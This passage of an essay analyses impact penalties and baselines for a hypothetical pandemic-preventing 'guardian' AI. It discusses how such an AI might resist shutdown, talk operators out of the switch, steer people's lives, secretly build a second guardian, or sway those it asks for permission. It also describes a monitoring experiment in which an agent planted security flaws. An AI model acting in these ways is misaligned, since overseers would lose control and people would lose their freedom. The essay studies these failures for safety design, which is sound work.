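The bottom row of the table is a bigger problem for a guardian than it looks. If the guardian's losses continue after shutdown, it would also lose reward for everything people changed once it was no longer there to stop them. Goertzel's plan for the Nanny to hand over to a more intelligent AI after 200 years would be about the largest departure from the starting state imaginable. If the losses stop at shutdown, the penalty gives the guardian no reason to resist being shut down, though the task reward still does. In either case,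 the penalty protects only the physical switch. It would count cutting the wire as a change from the world of 2040, but may not count talking the operators out of using the switch.

### A present that people have survived

The most conservative argument for the baseline is that holding the world near its starting state keeps it in conditions that people know they can survive. The world of 2040 has problems, but they have not killed everyone, and nobody knows whether people would survive in the worlds that new technologies might produce.

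But a civilization can survive a state for a while without being able to survive it indefinitely. Suppose the world of 2040 has a constant 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that ends civilization. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If the risk never falls, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell built this point into an economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, technology raises consumption and can either create or reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ends civilization or its prospects. They argued that faster progress may raise the yearly risk in the short run but typically lowers the chance that the catastrophe ever happens. A society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It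 is also richer, so it values extra consumption less and will give up more of it for safety. Under good policy, the yearly risk rises with technology and then falls. The conclusion can fail if policy is bad enough or if speed itself adds to the danger.

Whether stagnation or risky progress is safer depends heavily on the length of time considered. In an invented example, stagnation carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, while progress carries a risk of 0.3 per cent a year for a century, after which new protections cut the annual risk to 0.001 per cent.

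| Years | Chance of survival under stagnation | Chance of survival with progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 74% |
| 200 | 82% | 74% |
| 300 | 74% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 73% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 67% |

On these figures, stagnation is safer over Goertzel's 200-year term, so the survivability argument has some force for a short pause. The case against it depends on the pause being long. It also depends on risk eventually falling, which is not guaranteed.

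A defender could add that the guardian itself would reduce the risk. If it cut the yearly figure from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise to about 90 per cent. But it would do this by preventing catastrophes, which doesn't require freezing anything else. The freeze would make the remaining risk harder to remove, because a better vaccine or a new defence against asteroids is also a departure from the world of 2040.

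Another objection is that the choice of 2040 as the year to preserve may be arbitrary. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this sort of preference in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease some quantity needs to explain why the present level is the best, or at least why moving away from it in either direction makes things worse. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, a preference for the existing state merely because it exists.

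If engineers finished the guardian in 2045 instead of 2040, it would protect the world of 2045 and treat a return to the world of 2040 as damage. Someone who favours the starting-state baseline has to explain why the right arrangement of the world depends on an engineering schedule.

Bostrom and Ord allowed that some explanations succeed, including transition costs and the risk of unforeseen harm. The survivability argument appeals to the risk of unforeseen harm, but it doesn't single out 2040. People survived 1990 as well, with fewer dangerous technologies, so if a record of survival were all that mattered, the guardian should perhaps return the world to 1990, which hardly anyone would accept. The transition costs of going back are a good reason not to do it, but they don't justify forbidding further change.

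The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the existing world with an argument to which the reversal test does not apply. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that a valuable thing gives people a reason to keep that very thing, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. A person can love an old college and still believe that a better one is possible. Cohen's conservative does not claim that the present level of anything is the best one, and so does not have to explain why it would be.

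This is the most serious ethical case for caring about a starting state. If everything were replaced by something slightly better, the world would lose something that a sum of the benefits leaves out. The form of an impact penalty suits this case rather well, because Cohen thought a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to conserve, just as a large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty.

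However, Cohen defended existing things that have value, and did not extend the defence to injustice. A starting-state baseline protects malaria and unjust laws along with the college. It may also destroy what people value in the things it protects. A language that nobody may add words to, or a college that admits no new students, is no longer what its admirers wanted to keep. Designers who took Cohen seriously would penalize the loss of particular valuable things, and would need people to tell the guardian which things those are.

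## Other baselines and narrower penalties

A replacement for the starting-state baseline has to leave ordinary change alone, let the guardian prevent catastrophes, and make it careful about its methods. Any two of these are fairly easy to get. With no penalty, the guardian has no reason to stop elections and is free to stop pandemics, but it will close a thousand laboratories to do so. With a huge penalty on everything it does, the guardian does nothing, so it leaves ordinary change alone but fails to prevent catastrophes.

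### The inaction baseline and offsetting

The inaction baseline removes the penalty for what other people do, and in the simulated sushi restaurant this was enough to stop the agent from interfering with the diner's meal. But the baseline causes a problem when the guardian prevents a disaster. Suppose that in 2045 it blocks an order for DNA and so prevents a pandemic that would have killed 20 million people. From then on, the comparison world is one in which the pandemic happened. The 20 million survivors, their jobs and their later children all count as deviations from that world, so the guardian would lose less reward if the real world looked more like the one with the pandemic.

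Offsetting means undoing the results of one's own action to return to the baseline. Lindner and colleagues explain it with the vase on the conveyor belt, which falls and breaks unless the robot takes it off. Suppose the robot earns 50 points, once, for removing the vase, and the intact vase then counts as a deviation of 1 at each of the 20 remaining steps. If the robot leaves the vase off the belt, it ends with 50 − 20β. If it collects the 50 points and puts the vase back, it keeps nearly all of them. The designers wanted the vase kept intact but rewarded only its removal. In all but simple tasks, designers can't reward every consequence that makes the task worth doing.

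A guardian that earns reward for each day without an engineered pandemic would not release the pandemic afterwards, because it would lose that reward. But the reward does not depend on what else happens to the people it saved. The guardian could let hospitals run out of medicine, bringing the number of deaths back towards the forecast, and still earn its reward every day. An AI that had cured cancer could similarly keep the worldwide death rate where it would have been without the cure.

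A deviation measure that counts only losses of reachable states would relieve much of this pressure. Saving people makes few states unreachable, since the guardian could still bring about the ruined world. But also counting gains helps keep an AI from resisting shutdown.

Designers can't just forbid offsetting either, because some of it is good behaviour. A robot going to the shops has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. Closing the door is also offsetting, because it undoes an effect of the robot's own action. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an AI should undo what it did as a means to the task, such as opening the door, and leave alone what follows from completing the task. A guardian that closed a road to search a lorry should reopen the road but should not cause the deaths it prevented. Lindner and colleagues found that the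 existing baselines either permit both kinds of offsetting or remove the incentive for both, and concluded that the problem needed a new baseline.

### A forecast in place of a snapshot

Even without an averted pandemic, an inaction baseline can give the guardian a reason to control people. Suppose it closes one laboratory in March 2040. The forty employees look for other work, and some move to other cities. Ten years later, they have married people they would never have met and had children who would not otherwise exist. Their lives are ordinary, but the guardian loses reward for every difference the closure caused. It could reduce the loss by steering the employees towards the lives they would have led if the laboratory had stayed open.

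In a more extreme version of this thought experiment, an AI alters its own programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done if it had stayed inactive. It also takes control of the weather so that its later actions can't disturb the weather. The baseline is now a forecast instead of a snapshot of 2040, so the guardian has a reason to make people match the predicted 2050. It tolerates ordinary change as long as the forecast includes the same change.

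The formal test for interference doesn't detect this incentive, because it leaves out the task reward. Without a task, the guardian could do nothing and match the comparison world exactly. Once it has acted to complete a task, the two worlds differ, and it can then gain by making them more alike.

How strongly the AI would push to stop ordinary change depends on how much detail the designers include when describing the world. If they record only how many people live in each city and how healthy they are, the employees' new marriages barely affect the measured impact. Lindner and colleagues credit the idea of using a coarser description to Armstrong and Levinstein, but see two difficulties with it. A small disturbance can still grow into something that even a coarse description includes, such as a storm on a particular day. And an advanced AI might need to revise its description of the world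 to predict well, in which case the designers would no longer control how detailed it was.

The same sensitivity makes β hard to set. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving about, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If only atypical actions have large and unpredictable effects, the penalty discourages things the AI rarely needs to do. If moving about has such effects too, a high β stops the AI from working at all, while a low one may fail to distinguish a hurricane the AI caused from the ordinary weather it disturbed. A guardian would presumably be very good at prediction, which makes this worse, because an AI that foresees more of the consequences of opening a door loses reward for more of them.

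Designers also have to decide what inaction means. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI that does nothing is slightly different from an AI that nobody deployed, since its presence can affect its surroundings. The difference could be large for a guardian, because laboratories that knew about it might take more care even if it never acted. That extra care counts as the guardian's impact if the baseline is a world where nobody built it, but not if the baseline is a world where it exists and does nothing.

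The penalty can fail completely if there are two guardians, and operators might well want a second to take over when the first breaks down. If the first did nothing, the second would block the DNA order instead, so the first can calculate that its own action makes almost no difference. The second can calculate the same, and together they could close every laboratory in a country while each had a penalty near zero. Designers who know about both guardians can define inaction as both doing nothing. This would be harder if the first guardian had secretly built the second.

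The world without the AI works better as a yardstick for judging an AI than as a target for steering it, and Marklund and colleagues use it in this way. Their baseline value, V∅, is how good things are expected to be, by the designer's own preferences, if nobody deploys the AI and people carry on as they would. Their orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. They call a performance V η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

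V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

η is 0 when performance equals the baseline value, and 1 when people lose everything they have gained or would have gained. In a toy world of 48 by 48 squares, where people usually move the world one square closer to the best square, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 is what the starting state would be worth if it lasted forever, and the other 3.7 comes from people's later improvements.

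An AI that froze this toy world on its first day would therefore obtain 4.1, about 47 per cent of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues do not make this calculation, and they call their choice of probabilities "quite arbitrary", so the percentage has no meaning outside the example. But under their definition a freeze is a loss even if nothing that existed at the start gets worse, whereas a starting-state penalty would give the same freeze a perfect score.

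This standard is easy to meet for a guardian that averts a disaster. If a severe pandemic would have occurred without the guardian, it could prevent the pandemic, ban all new music and medicine for a century, and still leave people better off than the baseline value requires.

### Comparing one action at a time

With a stepwise inaction baseline, the guardian loses reward only for the difference its latest action makes. Today's comparison world already contains the people it saved in 2045 and the former employees in their new cities. The guardian therefore gains nothing by undoing the rescue, and it no longer has a snapshot or a long forecast that it could try to make people's lives match.

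In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. Vika's post gives the example of an AI that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the AI did nothing at that moment, so the AI incurs no penalty. Designers therefore usually add inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what follows if the AI does nothing from now on. They compare a forecast from the state after the action with one from the state without it. The vase breaks only in the first forecast, so the AI incurs the penalty when it lets go.

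For a guardian, rollouts bring back part of the problem with averted catastrophes. If it blocks an order that would have led to a pandemic, only one of the two forecasts contains the pandemic, which is an enormous impact under a measure that counts all differences. Blocking a harmless order makes almost no difference. The penalty would therefore most discourage the guardian from blocking the orders it most needs to block, though the guardian would incur it only once.

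Rollouts also fail to make the AI clean up after itself. When the shopping robot opens the front door, the forecast includes the vase that the wind will knock over, and the robot loses reward for it. But after that the open door is the default, so the robot has no further reason to close it and doesn't get the lost reward back if it does. The same post describes a car that accelerates towards its destination and will then keep its speed unless it brakes. If it comes to a red light with a pedestrian in the way, it will run the pedestrian over by default.

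An emergency measure could become permanent in the same way. If the guardian closes a border to stop an infected shipment, the closed border is part of the comparison world the next day. Reopening it would count as a new impact, so the penalty gives the guardian a small reason to leave it shut. A starting-state baseline would have given it a reason to reopen the border.

The stepwise comparison also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Suppose that by 2060 the guardian runs the disease checks at every airport and people have forgotten how to run them. If the guardian did nothing for a day, the airports would have no checks. It would then be comparing its actions with a disaster that could happen only because everyone had come to rely on it, and many harsh actions might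 look mild next to that disaster.

Designers could replace inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, but Lindner and colleagues warn that writing one takes time and isn't always possible. In the discussion below Vika's post, Alex Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen and penalizing departures from it. For a guardian, this might be the routine procedure of a competent public health agency. That would be a better default than an unattended airport, but somebody would have to keep the procedure up to date. Otherwise, the guardian would still be comparing its actions with what was normal in 2040.

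### Adjusting the penalty as the AI works

Overman and Bayati developed the comparison with a cautious default into a method that today's language-model agents can use. At each step, the agent considers several actions, including a default such as deferring to a person. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, scores each action. The penalty for action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

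Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the default action. The agent chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is, and λ plays the part of β. Instead of fixing λ in advance, the method changes it after every step:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ runs from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for a full violation. The target α is the average loss that the designers will accept, and η (not the η of Marklund and colleagues) sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a violation and less cautious after a harmless action.

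Overman and Bayati proved that after n steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the initial λ and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the second term is 11/n, which allows an excess of 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 1 point after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. It requires that the default action never causes a loss.

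They tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it was secretly instructed to insert a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the solutions in ten calls without being told what flaws to look for. The quickest solution, which was always written without that instruction, was the default.

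| Rule for choosing a solution | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |

The weaker models kept the stronger one close to the target, but at a target of 5 per cent the agent solved only slightly more problems than the default did. In a text adventure game with a target of 15 per cent, the method reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent of steps without reducing game reward.

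This approach leaves ordinary change alone because the agent compares two of its own possible actions in the same state. But the way it learns caution suits a guardian much less well. With the software test's η of 0.3 and a target of 5 per cent, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions reverse the increase from one violation. That may be tolerable for software flaws that somebody can repair. A guardian can't learn from a pandemic and then try again, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. During an outbreak there may also be no harmless default. Neither their method nor the yardstick that Marklund and colleagues propose gives designers a way to find out which changes the AI caused in a real society after decades of change.

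### An AI that ties its own hands

Changing the baseline leaves another problem unsolved. In the discussion below Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the stepwise inaction penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that an AI may have an incentive to restrict its own later actions. An AI that only maximizes reward never gains by destroying its own options, because it can leave them unused. But attainable utility depends on what the AI could do, so destroying an option can change the penalty.

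Suppose a robot has to get to a blue button, and it loses reward whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. Each step towards the blue button changes its distance from the red one, so each step is penalized. If the robot first disables itself so that it can't reach the red button for a while, it is penalized once. It can then walk to the blue button without further penalty, because it can't reach the red one from anywhere along the way.

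In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong asked whether the inconsistency comes from restarting the baseline at every step or from a penalty that depends on the best the AI could do under any of its own policies. He concluded that the second is the cause. A starting-state baseline combined with attainable utility therefore has the same fault, while a measure such as plain distance avoids it, at least formally. He added that a formally consistent AI, one that doesn't want to change its later choices, can still put itself in a position where it can't make some of them.

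A guardian with a starting-state baseline could limit its own abilities instead of stopping progress, and this could even be harmless. Suppose people build new roads, and its robots can now reach three times as many places in a day as in 2040. Under absolute attainable utility, the guardian could cancel the gain by slowing its robots, and the road builders could carry on. But it could also cancel the penalty for its own actions this way. If it seized a port, it might disable other equipment until its total abilities were back at their 2040 level. The people who had run the port would not get it back, and the guardian might lack the disabled equipment in the next emergency.

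### Resetting the starting state

Designers could keep the simplicity of a recorded starting state but make a new record every year. On 1 January 2041, a record of the world that day would replace the 2040 record as the baseline, so the guardian would never lose reward for more than one year of ordinary change at a time.

The earlier model of a freeze shows the effect of resetting the baseline every year. Ordinary change adds δ units of deviation a year, the machinery of suppression is a deviation of 10δ, and the guardian works for 200 years. If the guardian leaves society alone, the deviation rises from 0 to δ during each year and then returns to 0, so it averages δ/2 and totals 100δ over the 200 years. If the guardian builds the machinery at the start, the machinery counts as a deviation of 10δ for the first year only, then becomes part of the baseline.

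| Total deviation over 200 years | Baseline fixed at 2040 | Baseline reset every year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave society alone | 20,000δ | 100δ |
| Suppress all ordinary change | 2,000δ | 10δ |

Suppression still produces a tenth of the deviation that ordinary change does. Yearly resets leave the 20-year threshold unchanged, but they greatly reduce the penalty that suppression avoids. If suppression also loses the guardian 400βδ of task reward, the guardian would still suppress change under the fixed baseline, because doing so avoids a penalty of 18,000βδ. Under yearly resets, suppression would avoid only 90βδ, so the guardian would leave society alone. A guardian that looked no further ahead than the next reset would leave society alone even without the lost reward, because ordinary change would produce a deviation of only half of δ in that time, while suppression would produce 10δ.

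Unfortunately, the penalty for the guardian's own lasting changes falls by the same factor of 200. If the guardian takes over a ministry and keeps it, it loses reward for one year. After that, returning the ministry to its staff would count as the deviation. Designers could get the same result for lasting changes by dividing β by 200.

Resets also favour permanent measures over temporary ones. Closing a laboratory for three months incurs three months of penalty. Under the fixed baseline, closing it for 200 years incurs 800 times as much, but under yearly resets it incurs at most four times as much. If the guardian closes the laboratory on 31 December, it is penalised for only one day. A guardian that took control of 1 per cent of the world's police each year would control all of them after a century without ever being more than 1 per cent away from its baseline.

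Krakovna considered instead restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the AI earns a reward. A reader commenting on her post summarized this as using the last rewarded state as the baseline. Krakovna replied that this would be a starting-state baseline, whereas her version works out what would follow from that state if the AI did nothing. Her version suits an AI that earns reward rarely. The pandemic guardian earns reward every day, so its baseline would restart every day and behave much like the stepwise one, with the same closed borders.

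### Protecting a few things

If a penalty on all change covers too much, designers can protect a short list of quantities and ignore the rest. The guardian would then have no direct reason to prevent changes in music or slang. A short list might also be easier for people to understand and debate than an average over every possible state of the world.

| Protected quantity | Ordinary change that no longer counts | What the designers have to decide |
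|---|---|---|
| Human lives | Customs, elections, most inventions | Whether deaths from risks that people chose should count |
| People's power to remove their rulers | Births, deaths, most inventions | Which institutions count, and whether people may give this power away |
| The guardian's own power | Almost everything people do among themselves | How much power the guardian needs |

Penalizing changes in only a short list of quantities narrows the guardian's interference but doesn't remove it. If the guardian loses reward for every death since 2040, it could reduce deaths by forbidding mountaineering, alcohol and private cars. If it were penalized for changes in population size, it would have a reason to control births as well. So the designers still need a baseline that doesn't penalize the guardian for what other people do, even for a quantity everyone agrees is important.

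Penalizing only losses helps in some cases. Suppose people can vote out their rulers in 100 countries in 2040. If the guardian loses reward for any departure from 100, it has a reason to stop the next dictatorship from becoming a democracy. If it loses reward only when the number falls below 100, democracy can spread. But once the number reaches 130, the guardian could help overthrow 30 of those governments without penalty. Designers could raise the minimum as the number rises, but they would then have to decide what the guardian should do when voters freely elect someone who promises to abolish elections.

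The last row of the table avoids most of these questions. In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner distinguished between using impact measures to stop a very capable AI from seeking catastrophic amounts of power and using them to prevent undesirable side effects. He thought the first purpose was more important, and believed that a clean solution to it, if one existed, would not need to represent what things mean to people. Preventing side effects would need some representation of this. A penalty based on what an AI can achieve might never register a vase broken on the other side of the planet.

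Koen Holtman, arguing with him there, doubted that designers could get far without such meaning. He asked how an AI should choose between driving over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats, since people have definite views on this that nobody could reproduce by adjusting a few constants. He also thought that power becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more agents with different goals share a world, so he wanted models that represented at least two of them. A guardian shares its world with billions of people, and a limit that ignored how its power compared with theirs would miss a case in which its power stayed the same while theirs fell.

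Limiting the guardian's own power seems to be the most promising of the narrow penalties, because it leaves people alone and restrains the guardian where a mistake would be most dangerous. But the limit can also hinder the guardian in preventing catastrophes. If machines for making DNA become cheap enough for every school to own one, a guardian limited to the powers it had in 2040 may be unable to monitor them. People would therefore have to authorize a higher limit from time to time.

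### Asking permission

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a way for an AI to ask before it changes things. They divide the features of the environment into those the AI may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The AI treats the unknown features as forbidden until someone gives permission. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet, while others require the robot to move boxes that may hold fragile objects or to open a door.

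Asking about every feature would exhaust the user, so the robot first works out which ones could matter. For example, if no sensible route would touch a certain box, it doesn't ask about that box. When it can ask about only a few features, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose compared with asking the best question.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts with no route it knows is permitted. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists. Suppose a guardian can inspect a shipment in two ways. Both involve entering a warehouse, but one also involves opening the containers and the other questioning the crew. The guardian thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people will allow it to enter the warehouse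 and a 60 per cent chance that they will allow each of the other two actions. If it asks about the warehouse first, a refusal rules out both methods, and it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it starts with the containers because permission is likelier, and leaves the warehouse until last, it needs 2.24.

Permission can also carry conditions. Zhang and colleagues mention doors that the robot may open if it closes them by the end of the task. Such conditions deal with both the open front door and the closed border, because people could allow the guardian to close a border for at most 30 days. The guardian would not need a general theory of good and bad offsetting, since people would have told it which changes to reverse.

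However, both papers define a change by comparison with the initial state. The robot must never enter a state in which a forbidden or unknown feature differs from its starting value, and Zhang and colleagues assume that only the robot changes these features. That assumption is false in a society, where other people change things too. If somebody else moved a box, the robot would be in a forbidden state, so it would have to prevent the move if it could. People could avoid this only by listing in advance every kind of change they might want to make. If the guardian needs permission only for its own actions, the list is much shorter and people don't need the guardian's approval to live their lives.

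The method also requires someone who can answer the AI's questions. Zhang and colleagues tested it in simulations with one user who knows every answer, and the largest simulation had 40 carpets on a 10 by 10 grid. A guardian would have to decide whose permission counts for closing a border, and people on the two sides might disagree. It might have only hours to ask. Legislatures could authorize certain measures before an emergency, as they already do with quarantine, but they would have to foresee which ones the guardian would need.

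A more serious problem is that a capable guardian could influence the answers. In these simulations, the user has already made up her mind, and the question can't change it. But a guardian that earned more task reward when people agreed would have a reason to ask at a frightening moment, or to ask the official most likely to say yes. It could do this without lying, by describing every danger accurately and leaving out the less intrusive alternative. Krakovna and colleagues had a more modest doubt, about whether an AI could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects at all.

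Designers could have people who don't depend on the guardian for information write the questions, and make every permission expire after a fixed time. An impact measure might help those people decide what to ask about. Instead of subtracting reward, it would sort a plan's expected effects by size and show people the largest first. The expiry dates would prevent a single vote made in fear from binding people for 200 years, although each renewal would give the guardian another chance to persuade them.
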